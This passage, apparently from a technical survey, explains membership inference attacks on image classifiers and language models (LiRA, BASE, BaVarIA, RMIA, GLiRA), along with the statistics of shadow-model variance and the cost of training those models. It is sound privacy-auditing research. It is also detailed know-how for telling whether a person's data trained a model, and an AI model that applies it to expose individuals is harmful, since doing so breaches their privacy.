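| 128 | 0.09σ | 6% | 0.19% | 0.13% |

Underestimating the standard deviation raises the FPR more than overestimating it lowers it. An estimate that is 13% too large lowers the FPR from 0.1% to 0.025%, while one that is 13% too small adds 0.25 percentage points. This is why the averages in the last column, which also include the error in the mean, are all above 0.1%.

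For record A from the earlier examples, the correct threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate is a φ of 5.64, or a confidence of 99.6%. If the φ values from four OUT models happen to be too close together, the estimated threshold could be 3.74, or 97.7%.

Small samples also give standard deviations that are too low on average. Part of this bias comes from taking a square root. The rest comes from the code, since Brännvall finds that LiRA's scores match a version that divides the sum of squares by n instead of the usual n − 1. Together, these make the estimate about 20% too small on average with four values and about 2% too small with 32.

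With too few shadow models, an auditor's reported FPR stays right, but the ranking of records becomes less reliable. Suppose training has no effect on some record, so its φ has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 whether or not the model trained on it. The true Λ is then 1. The target model's φ is 4, a value that about one model in 44 would reach. Now suppose the IN standard deviation is overestimated by its typical error and the OUT standard deviation is underestimated by the same amount. With four shadow models per curve, the estimates are 1.41 and 0.59, and Λ comes out at 48. With 32 per curve it comes out at 2.2, and with 128 at 1.5.

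A pool of 50,000 pictures contains many records like this one. With four models per curve, some of these records land near the top of the list by chance. The auditor has to raise the threshold above them and therefore misses some real members.

Errors in the spread matter more than errors in the mean because the formula for log Λ divides by σ². An OUT standard deviation that is 41% too small almost triples the OUT term. An error of half a standard deviation in the mean matters less for records whose IN and OUT curves are four or five standard deviations apart, which are the records LiRA can identify.

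### The 2022 curve and global variance

Carlini and colleagues plotted the online attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10 against the number of shadow models, from 4 to 512. The curve rises only a little beyond 64 models. It drops fast below 64, which they attribute to the difficulty of fitting a Gaussian to so few points.

They also tested a remedy called global variance. The tester still calculates μ_in and μ_out separately for each record, but uses one standard deviation σ_in and one σ_out for all records, where the full attack estimates them for each record (per-example variance). With eight shadow models and 50,000 pictures, each global standard deviation is estimated from 200,000 values, compared with four for each per-example one, so its sampling error is negligible.

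The price is a bias. Models agree closely about some pictures and disagree widely about others, and one shared spread is wrong for nearly all of them. As Carlini and colleagues define it, the shared variance also takes in the differences between records' means, which makes it wider than the spread of a typical record. That matters less than it sounds. If σ_in and σ_out are equal, making both of them twice as wide divides every log Λ by four and leaves the ranking alone. (An outsider who reads Λ as literal odds would be misled.)

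With fewer than 64 shadow models, the attack worked better with one global variance for all records than with a separate variance for each. With 1,024, global variance gave a TPR of 7.9%, against 8.4% for per-example variance, so treating all records as equally noisy lowers the TPR only slightly even when the tester has enough shadow models to estimate each record's variance.

There is no exact number of values at which to switch between the two methods. According to Brännvall, the released LiRA code uses global variance when a curve has fewer than about 32 values. But Carlini and colleagues found that global variance also worked best against Huy Phan's models, where each picture had 43 OUT models. A standard deviation estimated from 43 values is typically off by 11%.

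Brännvall's experiments measure how much the remedy helps across 12 combinations of dataset and model, with 32 target models each. Averaged over the 12 combinations, at an FPR of 1%, eight shadow models give a TPR of 7.1% with per-example variance and 20.6% with LiRA as released, with global variance. With 254 models, per-example variance reaches 28.3%. So an auditor with eight models and global variance gets almost three-quarters of the TPR that 254 models give, at least at this fairly loose FPR.

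### From one parameter per record to four

Using a global variance is one way to reduce the number of estimates. Brännvall orders four attacks, BASE1 to BASE4, by how many numbers the tester estimates for each record. The series starts from the Gaussian likelihood ratio, and each simplification adds an assumption.

| Attack | Numbers per record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BASE4 | 4: μ_in, μ_out, σ_in, σ_out | (φ − μ_out)²/2σ_out² − (φ − μ_in)²/2σ_in² + log(σ_out/σ_in) |
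| BASE3 | 3: μ_in, μ_out, σ | ((μ_in − μ_out)/σ²) × (φ − (μ_in + μ_out)/2) |
| BASE2 | 2: μ_in, μ_out | (μ_in − μ_out) × (φ − (μ_in + μ_out)/2) |
| BASE1 | 1: a centre c | z − c, where z is any score that rises with the target's confidence |

BASE4 is LiRA with per-example variance. BASE3 assumes that a record's IN and OUT curves are equally wide, so both groups of shadow models contribute to one estimate of σ. BASE2 also assumes that σ is the same for every record. σ can then be left out of the score, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

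BASE1 makes the stranger assumption that the gap between a record's two means is proportional to its variance. The factor (μ_in − μ_out)/σ² in BASE3 is then the same for every record, so it drops out as well and only the distance from the midpoint remains. The tester can estimate the midpoint by averaging over all N shadow models without separating IN from OUT. Using z = log p and taking the logarithm of the average shadow confidence as the midpoint gives the online form of Lassila and colleagues' BASE, which ranks records exactly as the RMIA attack does at one of its settings.

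Brännvall also derives BASE1 by assuming an exponential distribution for the loss, and again by assuming a gamma distribution for the confidence. In all three derivations, one unit of extra confidence is equally strong evidence for every record, and records differ only in where the scale starts.

The three records from the offline example show what each number buys. These scores use the true means and standard deviations, with no sampling error:

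| | Record A | Record B | Record C |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASE1 | 0.19 | 0.006 | 0.15 |
| BASE2 | 8.95 | −0.48 | 0.58 |
| BASE3 | 2.86 | −0.21 | 0.58 |
| BASE4 | 3.75 | −0.21 | 0.58 |

Training raises φ by 5 for record A but by only 0.2 for record C. BASE1 cannot use this gap, so it scores C almost as high as A. BASE2 uses the gap and separates the two records clearly. Moving on to BASE3 and BASE4 makes less difference.

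With real shadow models, the tester has to estimate the gap, and the typical error is σ√(2/n) with n models per curve. For record C, four models per curve give an error of 0.71, more than three times the gap. With an error that large, BASE2 could easily give C a score of 2.6 instead of 0.58. BASE1 avoids that risk because its single estimate averages all eight models.

### Where the richer attacks overtake

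Averaging Brännvall's figures over the 12 combinations gives these TPRs at an FPR of 1%:

| Shadow models | BASE1 | BASE2 | BASE3 | BASE4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.7% | 19.4% | 16.0% | 7.1% |
| 64 | 19.2% | 23.9% | 26.5% | 26.6% |
| 254 | 19.7% | 24.5% | 27.7% | 28.3% |

As the number of shadow models grows, BASE4 goes from clearly the worst to the best, and Brännvall places the crossover at about 32 to 64 models. BASE1 improves almost not at all after 64, because the one number it estimates is already accurate and its assumptions limit its performance.

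Brännvall's rule is to match the attack's complexity to the number of shadow models. It predicts that BASE1 is best at 8 models, followed by BASE2, BASE3 and BASE4, and that the order reverses at 254. A score for how well the observed order fits this prediction supports it at low FPR on all 12 combinations. But much of that agreement comes from BASE4's collapse at eight models, because the score weights each pair of attacks by the distance between them. The evidence that BASE1, the simplest attack, is best at eight models is weaker. It beats BASE2 on six combinations and loses on the other six, sometimes heavily. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, for example, BASE1 catches 35.1% of members and BASE2 catches 56.6%.

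When N is small, LiRA as released uses a global variance, so it isn't one of the four rungs. It is closest to BASE2, and with eight models it matches or beats BASE2 on every combination. This small advantage may come from keeping separate global spreads for IN and OUT. LiRA also averages five points more than BASE1, though BASE1 scores higher on both CIFAR-10 models. For a tester with few models, avoiding per-example variance matters most, and also giving up the separate IN and OUT means usually isn't worth it.

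With many shadow models, the fourth parameter helps little. With 64 models, BASE3 beats BASE4 on eight of the 12 combinations. With 254, BASE4 wins on eight, and its average lead over all 12 is about half a point. Separate widths help mainly where members and non-members differ in spread, as on the smaller of the two location-record networks, where BASE4 identifies 45.2% of members and BASE3 identifies 42.1%.

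Brännvall also tried replacing the Gaussian formula with a logistic regression for each record, trained on the shadow models' outputs. With 64 models this didn't help. On CIFAR-10, a version with seven input features had a TPR of 11.0%, compared with 12.9% for LiRA. A more flexible score has more parameters to estimate, and 64 examples per record are too few to estimate them well.

### When the signal is weak

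The crossover depends on both the number of shadow models and how much the model leaks. Brännvall retrained four of the combinations with DP-SGD, a training method that limits how much any one record can change the weights and adds random noise to every update. DP-SGD shrinks the gap between a record's IN and OUT curves.

With 64 shadow models and no noise, BASE1 had a higher AUC than LiRA and the other Gaussian attacks on one of the four. At the three rising noise levels it was ahead on two, then three, then all four. At the highest level every attack was close to guessing. On CIFAR-10, LiRA caught 1.0% of members at an FPR of 1%, and BASE1 caught 1.3%. (Accuracy fell from 76% to 54%, so the protection was expensive.)

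This is unsurprising given the formula for the error in a gap. With 32 models per curve, the typical error is 0.25σ. Reducing it to 0.1σ takes 200 models per curve, or 400 in total, and a well-protected model may have gaps smaller than 0.1σ. An auditor who tests a defence with 64 shadow models and per-example variance may therefore find less leakage than a simpler attack would, and wrongly attribute the difference to the defence.

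### BaVarIA

LiRA's code ignores the variance of a record's own values when a curve has fewer than 32 of them, and relies on it completely from 32 onward. Brännvall sees a visible kink in LiRA's performance as a result, with an unusually large jump between 32 and 64 shadow models.

BaVarIA (Bayesian variance inference attack) replaces the switch with a gradual transition. The tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution over a record's unknown mean and variance before seeing that record's values, and updates it with Bayes' rule as the values come in. The prior is a normal-inverse-gamma distribution. The inverse-gamma part describes the variance and covers only positive numbers, since a variance can't be negative. The normal part describes the mean with a Gaussian around a central value, and this Gaussian is wider when the variance is larger. Statisticians like this combination because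 the updated distribution has the same form as the prior, so the update takes only a few additions and multiplications.

The tester sets the prior from the shadow models' outputs on all records, separately for IN and OUT. Its central mean is the global mean and its expected variance is the global variance, σ_g². Two further settings control how strongly the prior pulls, and Brännvall uses the same weak values for every dataset. With those values, the updated estimate of a record's variance works out as

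variance = (2σ_g² + n s² + (n/(n + 1)) d²) / (n + 2)

Here s² is the variance of the record's own n values (dividing by n), and d is the distance between the record's mean and the global mean. Leaving d aside, this is a weighted average of s² and the global variance, in which the global variance counts as much as two extra models. Its weight is a third when n is 4, about 6% when n is 32, and about 1.5% when n is 128. Statisticians call this pull towards a common value shrinkage.

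In the earlier example of a record that training doesn't affect, four models per curve turned a true Λ of 1 into 48. If the global standard deviation is 2 for both groups and the record's mean equals the global mean, shrinkage raises the OUT standard deviation from 0.59 to 1.25 and the IN standard deviation from 1.41 to 1.63, and Λ falls from 48 to 1.3.

For a record whose mean lies 5 away from the global mean, the d² term adds 3.3 to the variance when n is 4 and 0.2 when n is 128. Unusual records, which tend to leak most, therefore get the widest curves when there are few shadow models. This follows from the formula, and Brännvall doesn't test how much it weakens the attack.

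BaVarIA has two versions. The Gaussian version keeps LiRA's means and Gaussian ratio and changes only the variances. The Student-t version also shrinks the means toward the global mean, which counts as one extra model, and compares two Student-t curves. Bayes' rule gives a Student-t curve for the next value when the mean and variance are both uncertain. The curve approaches a Gaussian as n grows. With four values per curve, it has eight degrees of freedom, and about 0.7% of its area lies more than 3.09 units above the centre, compared with 0.1% for a Gaussian.

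With four shadow models in total, two per curve, the Student-t version raised the average AUC by 0.009 over LiRA but lowered the TPR at an FPR of 1% by 1.6 percentage points. The Gaussian version raised that TPR by 0.3 points. Brännvall attributes the Student-t version's drop to its heavy tails, which inflate the scores of members and non-members alike. The Gaussian version is therefore the better choice for an audit at low FPR.

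### BaVarIA against LiRA

With 64 shadow models, the Gaussian version of BaVarIA had an average TPR of 27.2% in the online setting, against 26.6% for LiRA. The offline difference was larger, 24.6% against 21.6%. Here are half of the 12 combinations:

| Dataset and model | LiRA, online | BaVarIA, online | LiRA, offline | BaVarIA, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 12.9% | 13.4% | 8.7% | 7.4% |
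| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 3.9% | 4.2% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 66.3% | 66.9% | 57.9% | 66.3% |
| CINIC-10, WideResNet | 18.0% | 18.7% | 12.3% | 18.1% |
| Location records, 3-layer network | 42.3% | 44.0% | 32.7% | 41.2% |
| Shopping records, 3-layer network | 3.1% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

Online, BaVarIA won on all 12, but differences this small depend partly on which 64 shadow models the tester draws. To remove this effect, Brännvall scored both attacks on identical sets of shadow models. BaVarIA still won on all 12, by between 0.25 and 0.91 points. On the location records in the table, its lead shrank from 1.7 points to 0.7. The 32 repeats behind each average also share one pool of models, so they aren't fully independent. The online gain looks real but too small to change anyone's conclusion about a model.

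The largest online gain, 1.8 points on average, came at 32 shadow models, where LiRA still uses global variance. With 254 models the two attacks give almost identical results, as expected, because the prior then has hardly any weight.

With eight shadow models, LiRA had the highest TPR on seven of the 12 combinations, including one tie with BaVarIA. BaVarIA's average TPR was still higher, 21.4% against 20.6%, because LiRA never led by more than half a point, while BaVarIA led by as much as 2.7 points on the Texas hospital records and the location records. Someone attacking a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight shadow models would do slightly better with LiRA.

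Brännvall repeated the comparison on a second collection of shadow models, trained without data augmentation or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). These models leaked far more, and the AUC on the CIFAR-10 ResNet rose from 0.613 to 0.874. With 64 models, the Student-t version had a higher TPR than LiRA on ten of the 12 combinations, and LiRA kept a marginal lead on the two CIFAR-100 models. With eight models, neither version of BaVarIA improved on LiRA at low FPR.

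The offline gain is more useful, and it persists as the tester adds models. With 254 models, it was still about two points, 25.4% against 23.3%. If a tester has no IN models for a record, n = 0 for its IN curve, so the update leaves the prior unchanged, and every record gets the same IN curve, with the global IN mean and variance.

Suppose the shared IN curve has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. Record A then gets a ratio of 42, and record C, which the one-sided offline test ranked above A, gets about 40. The order is now correct, but only barely, because C's high score comes from its own OUT curve and the shared IN curve doesn't reflect how little training affects C.

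LiRA's one-sided test beat BaVarIA offline on both CIFAR-10 models, by 1.4 points on the WideResNet and 0.7 on the ResNet. Brännvall suggests that LiRA's offline score is already strong on CIFAR-10 and that the variances are hardest to estimate there. Most researchers compare attacks on CIFAR-10, and a tester who checked only that dataset would reject BaVarIA.

BaVarIA also has a strong offline competitor, the small neural network from *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?*, which combines the raw loss with a calibrated score. With 64 models, that attack had the highest TPR on five of the 12 combinations, including both CIFAR-10 models, and BaVarIA had the highest on the other seven. Feeding BaVarIA's score and the raw loss into the same network raised BaVarIA's average TPR only from 24.6% to 24.7%, so BaVarIA's variances apparently already capture most of the information that a cruder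 attack gains from the raw loss.

### An error that more models don't remove

All the errors described so far shrink as N grows. Drawing every training set from one fixed pool also narrows the curves, and training more models doesn't fix that. Even 10,000 models trained from that pool would give a very precise estimate of the wrong variance.

Jälkö and colleagues measure the effect with a factor f, which is 1 minus the share of the pool that each model trains on, so training on half the pool gives f = 0.5. If all the variation between models came from the choice of records, the observed variance would be f times the true variance. With f = 0.5, a record whose curves are equally wide and lie two true standard deviations apart would have an estimated AUC of 0.98 instead of 0.92. A threshold meant for an FPR of 0.1% would be only 2.19 true standard deviations above the non-member mean, and the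 narrow spread alone would let 1.4% of non-members pass. That is four times the rate that a typical underestimate of the spread causes with 32 values per curve.

The simplest correction divides the observed variance by f. To check it, Jälkö and colleagues trained models on census records and on images of tissue samples, keeping the training set size constant and varying the pool size. As a reference, they used models trained on draws from a much larger population. The correction recovered the reference AUC on the tissue images, but on the census records it overcorrected when each model trained on a large share of the pool.

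The overcorrection happens because some of the variation between models has other sources, such as the randomness of training itself, and a fixed pool doesn't reduce that part. Jälkö and colleagues therefore also split the variance in two:

observed variance = f × (variance from the choice of records) + (all other variance)

This is a straight line in f, so a tester who trains shadow models at two different shares of the pool gets two points on the line and can solve for both parts. This version generally stayed closer to the reference on the census records. Jälkö and colleagues recommend using at least the simple correction in every audit with shadow models, since it takes no extra training. The two-part version requires a second set of shadow models and a careful choice of the two shares. If a share is small, few models train on any given record, so the IN variance is hard to estimate.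 If it is large, few models train without that record, and the OUT variance is hard to estimate.

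## What the shadow models cost to train

More shadow models give better estimates, but each one takes a full training run. The cost of an attack is

cost = N × T + N × Q × c

where T is the cost of training one model, Q is the number of queries to each model, and c is the cost of one query. Q is the number of records under test times the number of altered copies of each. The tester also queries the target model, but that adds only as much as one more shadow model's queries.

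For a small image classifier, training takes much more computation than querying. Suppose each model makes 100 passes over 25,000 pictures, or 2.5 million single-picture training steps. Each step takes about three times as much computation as a query, because it runs the model and then works backwards through it to calculate changes to the weights. Querying the model once for each of 50,000 pictures adds less than 1% to the training computation, and querying 18 copies of each adds 12%.

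Queries take more compute relative to training when a language model is trained in a single pass over its text. If the pool is twice the size of the training set, scoring all of it takes about two-thirds as much compute as the training did. An auditor can avoid most of that by scoring a sample.

### The CIFAR-10 bill

Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models on CIFAR-10. Each took six minutes, for a total of 1,536 minutes, or about 26 hours of machine time. That is less than two seconds for each of the 50,000 pictures in the pool.

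The runs are independent, so a tester with 256 machines could finish in six minutes, though the total machine time would still be 26 hours. Training only 64 models, beyond which the 2022 curve rises only a little, takes six and a half hours of machine time.

Records that arrive later cost far more in the online attack, because each batch needs new IN models:

| What the tester wants to score | New models | Machine time | Time per record |
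|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pool of 50,000 | 256 | 26 hours | 1.8 seconds |
| One later record | 128 | 13 hours | 13 hours |
| 1,000 later records that arrive together | 128 | 13 hours | 46 seconds |
| Any later record, offline attack | 0 | queries only | a fraction of a second |

Testing the single later record requires 25,000 times as much training as testing a record in the pool. If one new record arrived every day, the tester's machine would spend more than half its time training IN models.

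The estimate in the third row is a little optimistic. If all 1,000 new records are used to train every new model, the IN and OUT models differ by the whole batch, so a record's IN curve also reflects the effect of similar records in the batch. Including each record in the training data of a random half of the new models avoids this, but requires 256 new models.

### A new recipe needs new models

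A set of shadow models matches only one training recipe, though an auditor can save money by accepting a small mismatch. When Carlini and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34 using the smaller ResNet-18 for the shadow models, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell only from 5% to 4%. But an auditor who wants to compare recipes can't use one set for all of them, because the audit should measure the differences between recipes.

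Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, call the need to retrain models the main obstacle to routine, large-scale auditing with these attacks. They work on trusted research environments, which are secure facilities for research on sensitive data. Before a model can leave, its owners must show that it doesn't disclose information about individuals, and a facility may have many models to screen. The paper's experiments covered 44 combinations of 11 network designs, two learning rates and two settings for weight decay, a standard remedy against overfitting. At 64 shadow models per combination, that makes 2,816 training runs, all of small networks. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, describe another case, in which a company regularly retrains a model already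 in use and wants to check each version.

### When one run is already expensive

With N = 128 shadow models, the audit takes at least 128 times as much compute as training the model under audit, whatever the model's size. For a classifier that trains in six minutes, 128 runs in a row take about 13 hours. If one training run occupies a developer's whole cluster for three months, they would take 32 years.

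The computation needed to train a language model grows faster than the model's size. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Another rule, Chinchilla scaling, recommends about 20 tokens of training text per weight. Under these rules, a model with ten times the weights needs ten times the text and a hundred times the computation.

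### Four thousand language models

Most earlier attacks on large language models avoided shadow models because training them takes so much compute, and these attacks often did no better than guessing. It was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked too little to detect, until Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on their GPT-2-style models and did better than guessing.

The training sets followed the rule of 20 tokens per weight, so they ranged from about 500,000 texts for the model with 10 million weights to 51 million texts for the one with about a billion. By the rules of thumb, training the largest model once takes about 80 times as much compute as the entire 128-model attack on the smallest.

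To choose N, they attacked a model with 140 million weights, trained on 7 million texts, using different numbers of shadow models. Their text reports gains between numbers of "reference models", but their settings and plots indicate that these are counts of IN models, so N is twice as large. The AUCs below are worked back from the reported gains and the final AUC of about 0.68:

| IN models | N | AUC, approximate | Relative gain |
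|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.56 | |
| 8 | 16 | 0.63 | 13.3% |
| 64 | 128 | 0.68 | 7.6% |

Doubling the IN models again from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%, or about 0.001, so Hayes and colleagues stopped at N = 128. Gains usually shrink like this as sampling error falls. But they based the choice on AUC, which is not very sensitive to poor variance estimates. Those estimates matter most at low FPR, so a tester who cares about a few confident identifications might still gain from a larger N.

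### More passes, more leakage

With a single pass over the text, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 with no steady trend across model sizes. The TPR rose steadily with model size up to 302 million weights, then dropped sharply at 489 million.

These ups and downs may not mean much. Hayes and colleagues also trained the 140-million-weight model on 7 million texts in a second set-up, with quite different learning rates. After one pass its AUC was 0.573, compared with 0.678 in the first set-up. They attribute the gap to the learning rates and to variation between runs. That gap of about 0.1 for one model size is two-thirds as large as the whole spread between sizes.

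Repeated passes have a much clearer effect. In the second set-up, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. For a model of the same size trained on only about 500,000 texts, it rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and by the thirteenth pass the attack was nearly perfect. Hayes and colleagues describe these as checks on deliberately over-trained models. The risk still matters for anyone who trains repeatedly on a small private collection, which is closer to how an organisation might adapt a model to its own documents.

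They then varied model size and the number of training texts separately. With the training set fixed at about 8.3 million texts, the TPR rose steadily with model size. With the model fixed at 140 million weights, the AUC peaked at 0.753 for about a million texts and was below 0.7 for both 50,000 and 10 million. The low AUC at 50,000 is surprising because models trained on small sets normally leak more. A likely reason is that a single pass over 50,000 texts in batches of 128 gives the model only about 390 updates, too few to learn much.

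### Who is in the top thousand

Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest for the 140-million-weight model. Of these, 713 were members. Random guessing would have found about 500, because half of the pool were members.

This is a poor result for the attack's most confident predictions. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 attack correctly identified about 2,100 members with 25 false positives, so almost 99% of its positive predictions were right. Here, more than a quarter of the 1,000 texts were false positives, even though they would be the top 0.007% if they came from the whole pool of about 14 million.

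LiRA can detect that a text was in the training set even when there is no practical chance of the model reproducing it. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each high-scoring text and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50. The highest probability was about 0.7%, and most were around 10⁻⁴⁴ or lower.

### Unstable verdicts

Hayes and colleagues revised the paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference under the title *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. The new version keeps the limit of 0.7 under ordinary training. Its main addition is a test of whether the attack would classify a text the same way if the developer retrained the same model.

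They trained 127 target models, each with 302 million weights, on the same roughly 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the batches. They attacked all 127 with one set of 128 shadow models and set each target's threshold using its own non-members. The AUC averaged 0.752 with a standard deviation of only 0.007, but the attack's decisions about individual members varied a great deal between targets.

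A verdict on a text counts as a coin flip if the attack flagged that text as a member on 52 to 75 of the 127 targets, a rate that a statistical test can't distinguish from one half. At an FPR of 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of members were coin flips. Under a looser definition of 35 to 92 targets, 39.8% were. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack caught about 7.3% of members on a typical target. Of those catches, 15.4% were coin flips by the strict definition and 42.2% by the looser one.

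Batch order probably matters because models partly forget earlier training data. In a separate experiment, texts used near the end of training were easier to detect than those used early on. Changing the seed moves a text to a different point in training, so the attack may detect it in one target model and miss it in another.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that a positive verdict on such a text carries about as much weight as a coin toss, even when it is correct, which seems too strong. If the attack flags a member on half of the targets, its TPR for that member is 50%. How much a positive verdict proves also depends on how often the attack would flag the same text on models trained without it. This experiment can't measure that, because all 127 targets trained on the same texts. Verdicts on non-members were far steadier, and only 0.03% were coin flips at an FPR of 2%. A positive verdict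 on an unstable member may still be good evidence of membership, though a negative one means very little.

The targets in this test were also trained on about a thirtieth of the text that the 20-token rule recommends, which is why their AUC is above 0.7. The percentages may differ for models trained on a normal amount of text.

A real attacker faces the reverse of this experiment, with one fixed target and a set of shadow models that could have come out differently. Testing that directly would mean training about 128 sets of 128 models, or 16,384 in all. Hayes and colleagues did not do this because it would have taken about four times as many models as all their other experiments combined, but they expect it would show similar instability.

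### Beyond a billion weights

Dodd and colleagues ran LiRA on five GPT-2-style models of between 10 million and about a billion weights, using 127 shadow models. To limit the compute, they trained every model on only about 524,000 texts from C4. For the largest model, that is roughly a hundredth of what Hayes and colleagues used. They also trained eight models from the Pythia family, the largest with 2.8 billion weights. They judged that LiRA would take too much compute for these, so they ran RMIA, which needs far fewer shadow models.

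Dodd and colleagues also offer a reason why text is harder to attack than images. Their image classifiers usually agreed much more closely about a record when they had trained on it, so the IN curve was much narrower than the OUT curve. For the language models, the two curves were almost equally wide, which leaves LiRA with only a small shift in the mean. Their suggested explanation is that web text is so repetitive that a model has already learned most of what a passage contains from similar passages. Averaging the loss over hundreds of tokens also dilutes the signal from the few that matter.

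Hayes and colleagues found that removing duplicates from C4 lowered the AUC only from 0.683 to 0.680. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because their filter removed texts that share the same opening, about 4% of the collection, and would have missed passages that overlap in the middle or say the same thing in slightly different words.

The models in these experiments are all far smaller than commercial ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020. By the two rules of thumb, training a model with 100 billion weights once costs about 10,000 times as much as training one with a billion, and more than Hayes and colleagues spent on their whole study. Drawing random halves would also require a pool twice the size of the training set, unless the developer audited only a few hundred texts, as Aerni and colleagues did with pictures. Cheaper methods try to avoid the training runs.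 *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026), for example, describes an attack that trains no shadow models and instead estimates from the target model's own weights how much its scores could vary.

The results from smaller models also don't show a trend that could be extrapolated to larger ones. Larger models leaked more when the amount of training text stayed the same, but beyond about a million texts, more text reduced the leakage. Commercial developers increase model size and training text together, and when Hayes and colleagues did that, the AUC went up and down without a pattern.

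## Attacks that need fewer shadow models

LiRA needs many shadow models because it estimates the spread of confidence scores for every record, and ordinary shadow models vary a lot from one to the next. RMIA and BASE need fewer because they estimate fewer numbers per record. GLiRA and IMIA train shadow models to copy the target, so each one gives more information about it. Other methods train many shadow models in a single run, or train none.

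### RMIA

RMIA, the robust membership inference attack, comes from Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*. LiRA compares two possibilities, that the record was in the training set and that it wasn't. RMIA splits the second possibility into many. If record x was not in the training set, some other record z was there in its place, so the tester compares x with one z at a time:

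LR(x, z) = Pr(θ | x) / Pr(θ | z)

Here θ is the target model, and Pr(θ | x) is the probability that training on x and an otherwise random set of records produces it. Nobody can calculate that for a real network, but Bayes' rule turns the ratio into quantities that the tester can measure:

LR(x, z) = r(x) / r(z), where r(x) = p(x) / p̄(x)

p(x) is the target's confidence on x, and p̄(x) is the average confidence of the shadow models, half of them trained on x. So r(x) measures how much better the target does on x than a typical model does.

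Suppose the target model gives x a confidence of 0.99 and the shadow models average 0.45, so the ratio r(x) is 2.2. For one population record z, the confidences are 0.90 and 0.85, so r(z) is 1.06 and the pairwise ratio r(x)/r(z) is about 2.1. For another, they are 0.80 and 0.60, so r(z) is 1.33 and the pairwise ratio is about 1.65. RMIA's score for x is the share of population records for which the pairwise ratio is at least a threshold γ. Only the first record counts toward the score at γ = 2, the value that Zarifzadeh and colleagues use, but both count at γ = 1.

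At γ = 1 the score is x's percentile among the population records. If those records are non-members, about one in a thousand non-members will score in the top 0.1%, so a tester who wants an FPR of 0.1% can set the cut-off at 0.999.

Like BASE, RMIA has to correct p̄ offline, when it averages only OUT models. It assumes that a record's confidence with training is a straight-line function of its confidence without it. A record already at 1 can't rise any further, which leaves one constant, a, to choose:

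p_in = a × p_out + (1 − a)

Averaging p_in and p_out gives

p̄ = ½ ((1 + a) × p_out + (1 − a))

With a = 0.3, the value for CIFAR-10, a record on which OUT models average 0.1 gets a p̄ of 0.415, and one on which they average 0.9 gets 0.935. The tester chooses a by using one shadow model to attack another and keeping the value that gives the highest AUC. The chosen value ranged from 0.2 for shopping records to 1 for ImageNet, and at 1 the formula makes no correction.

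### RMIA with one model and with 254

The table gives each attack's AUC on CIFAR-10, followed by its TPR at an FPR of 0.01%. Each attack queried the target on 18 copies of each picture, and the figures are averages over ten targets.

| Shadow models | LiRA, offline | LiRA, online | RMIA, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.532 and 0.5% | not possible | 0.686 and 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.544 and 0.7% | 0.640 and 0.8% | 0.701 and 1.7% |
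| 4 | 0.546 and 1.0% | 0.670 and 1.4% | 0.710 and 2.9% |
| 127 | 0.552 and 1.4% | not given | 0.717 and 4.2% |
| 254 | not given | 0.720 and 3.4% | 0.723 and 4.3% (online) |

With a single shadow model, RMIA's AUC is already within 0.04 of the best in the table. But its TPR at low FPR more than triples as the number of models rises from one to 127, so an auditor who cares about confident identifications still gains from a large N. With four models, RMIA identifies about 85% as many members on CIFAR-10 as LiRA does with 254, and about two-thirds as many on CIFAR-100 (7.1% against 10.9%).

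RMIA's robustness seems to come from not fitting Gaussians. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also built a version that computes the pairwise ratio from fitted Gaussians. It did slightly better than ordinary RMIA with 64 models, but its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 6.6% lower with four. A single model gives a noisy but usable estimate of average confidence, but no estimate of the spread.

RMIA also works better when non-members look unlike the training data. When the non-members came from CINIC-10 instead of CIFAR-10, offline LiRA did little better than guessing, and on pure noise it did worse than guessing. RMIA's AUC was at least 21% higher than that of Ye and colleagues' attack. This matters to an attacker searching a very large set of candidate records, most of which look nothing like the training data.

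### Why BASE gives the same ranking

BASE drops the population records. Its online score is log p − log p̄, which is the logarithm of r(x). Lassila and colleagues proved that BASE has the same ROC curve as RMIA at γ = 1, a result that Brännvall builds on.

At γ = 1, x beats z exactly when r(x) ≥ r(z), so RMIA's score for x is the share of population records whose r is at most r(x). This score never decreases as r increases, so RMIA ranks records in the same order as r and log r, except that it ties records that beat exactly the same population records. A ROC curve depends only on the ranking, so RMIA and log r give the same curve apart from those ties.

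The same reasoning works for any other fixed γ, because dividing every r(x) by the same number doesn't change their order. That would explain why Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that small changes in γ hardly matter. It also explains why RMIA needs plenty of population records. With only 25, the score can take just 26 values, so many records tie. The AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.587 with 25 population records, 0.683 with 2,500, and 0.692 with 25,000.

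Zarifzadeh and colleagues argue that LiRA loses power because it never compares the record with the population. The equivalence counts against this explanation, because the population records add no information beyond r for an auditor who tries every threshold against known members. They do help an outsider, who has to choose a threshold for a given FPR without knowing which records are members.

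Neither attack accounts for the size of each record's own gap, so BASE1 scored record C, which training barely affects, almost as high as record A.

### GLiRA: shadow models distilled from the target

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *GLiRA* (Galichin, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) uses the target model as the teacher and trains every shadow model as its student. It then applies the offline LiRA test with OUT models.

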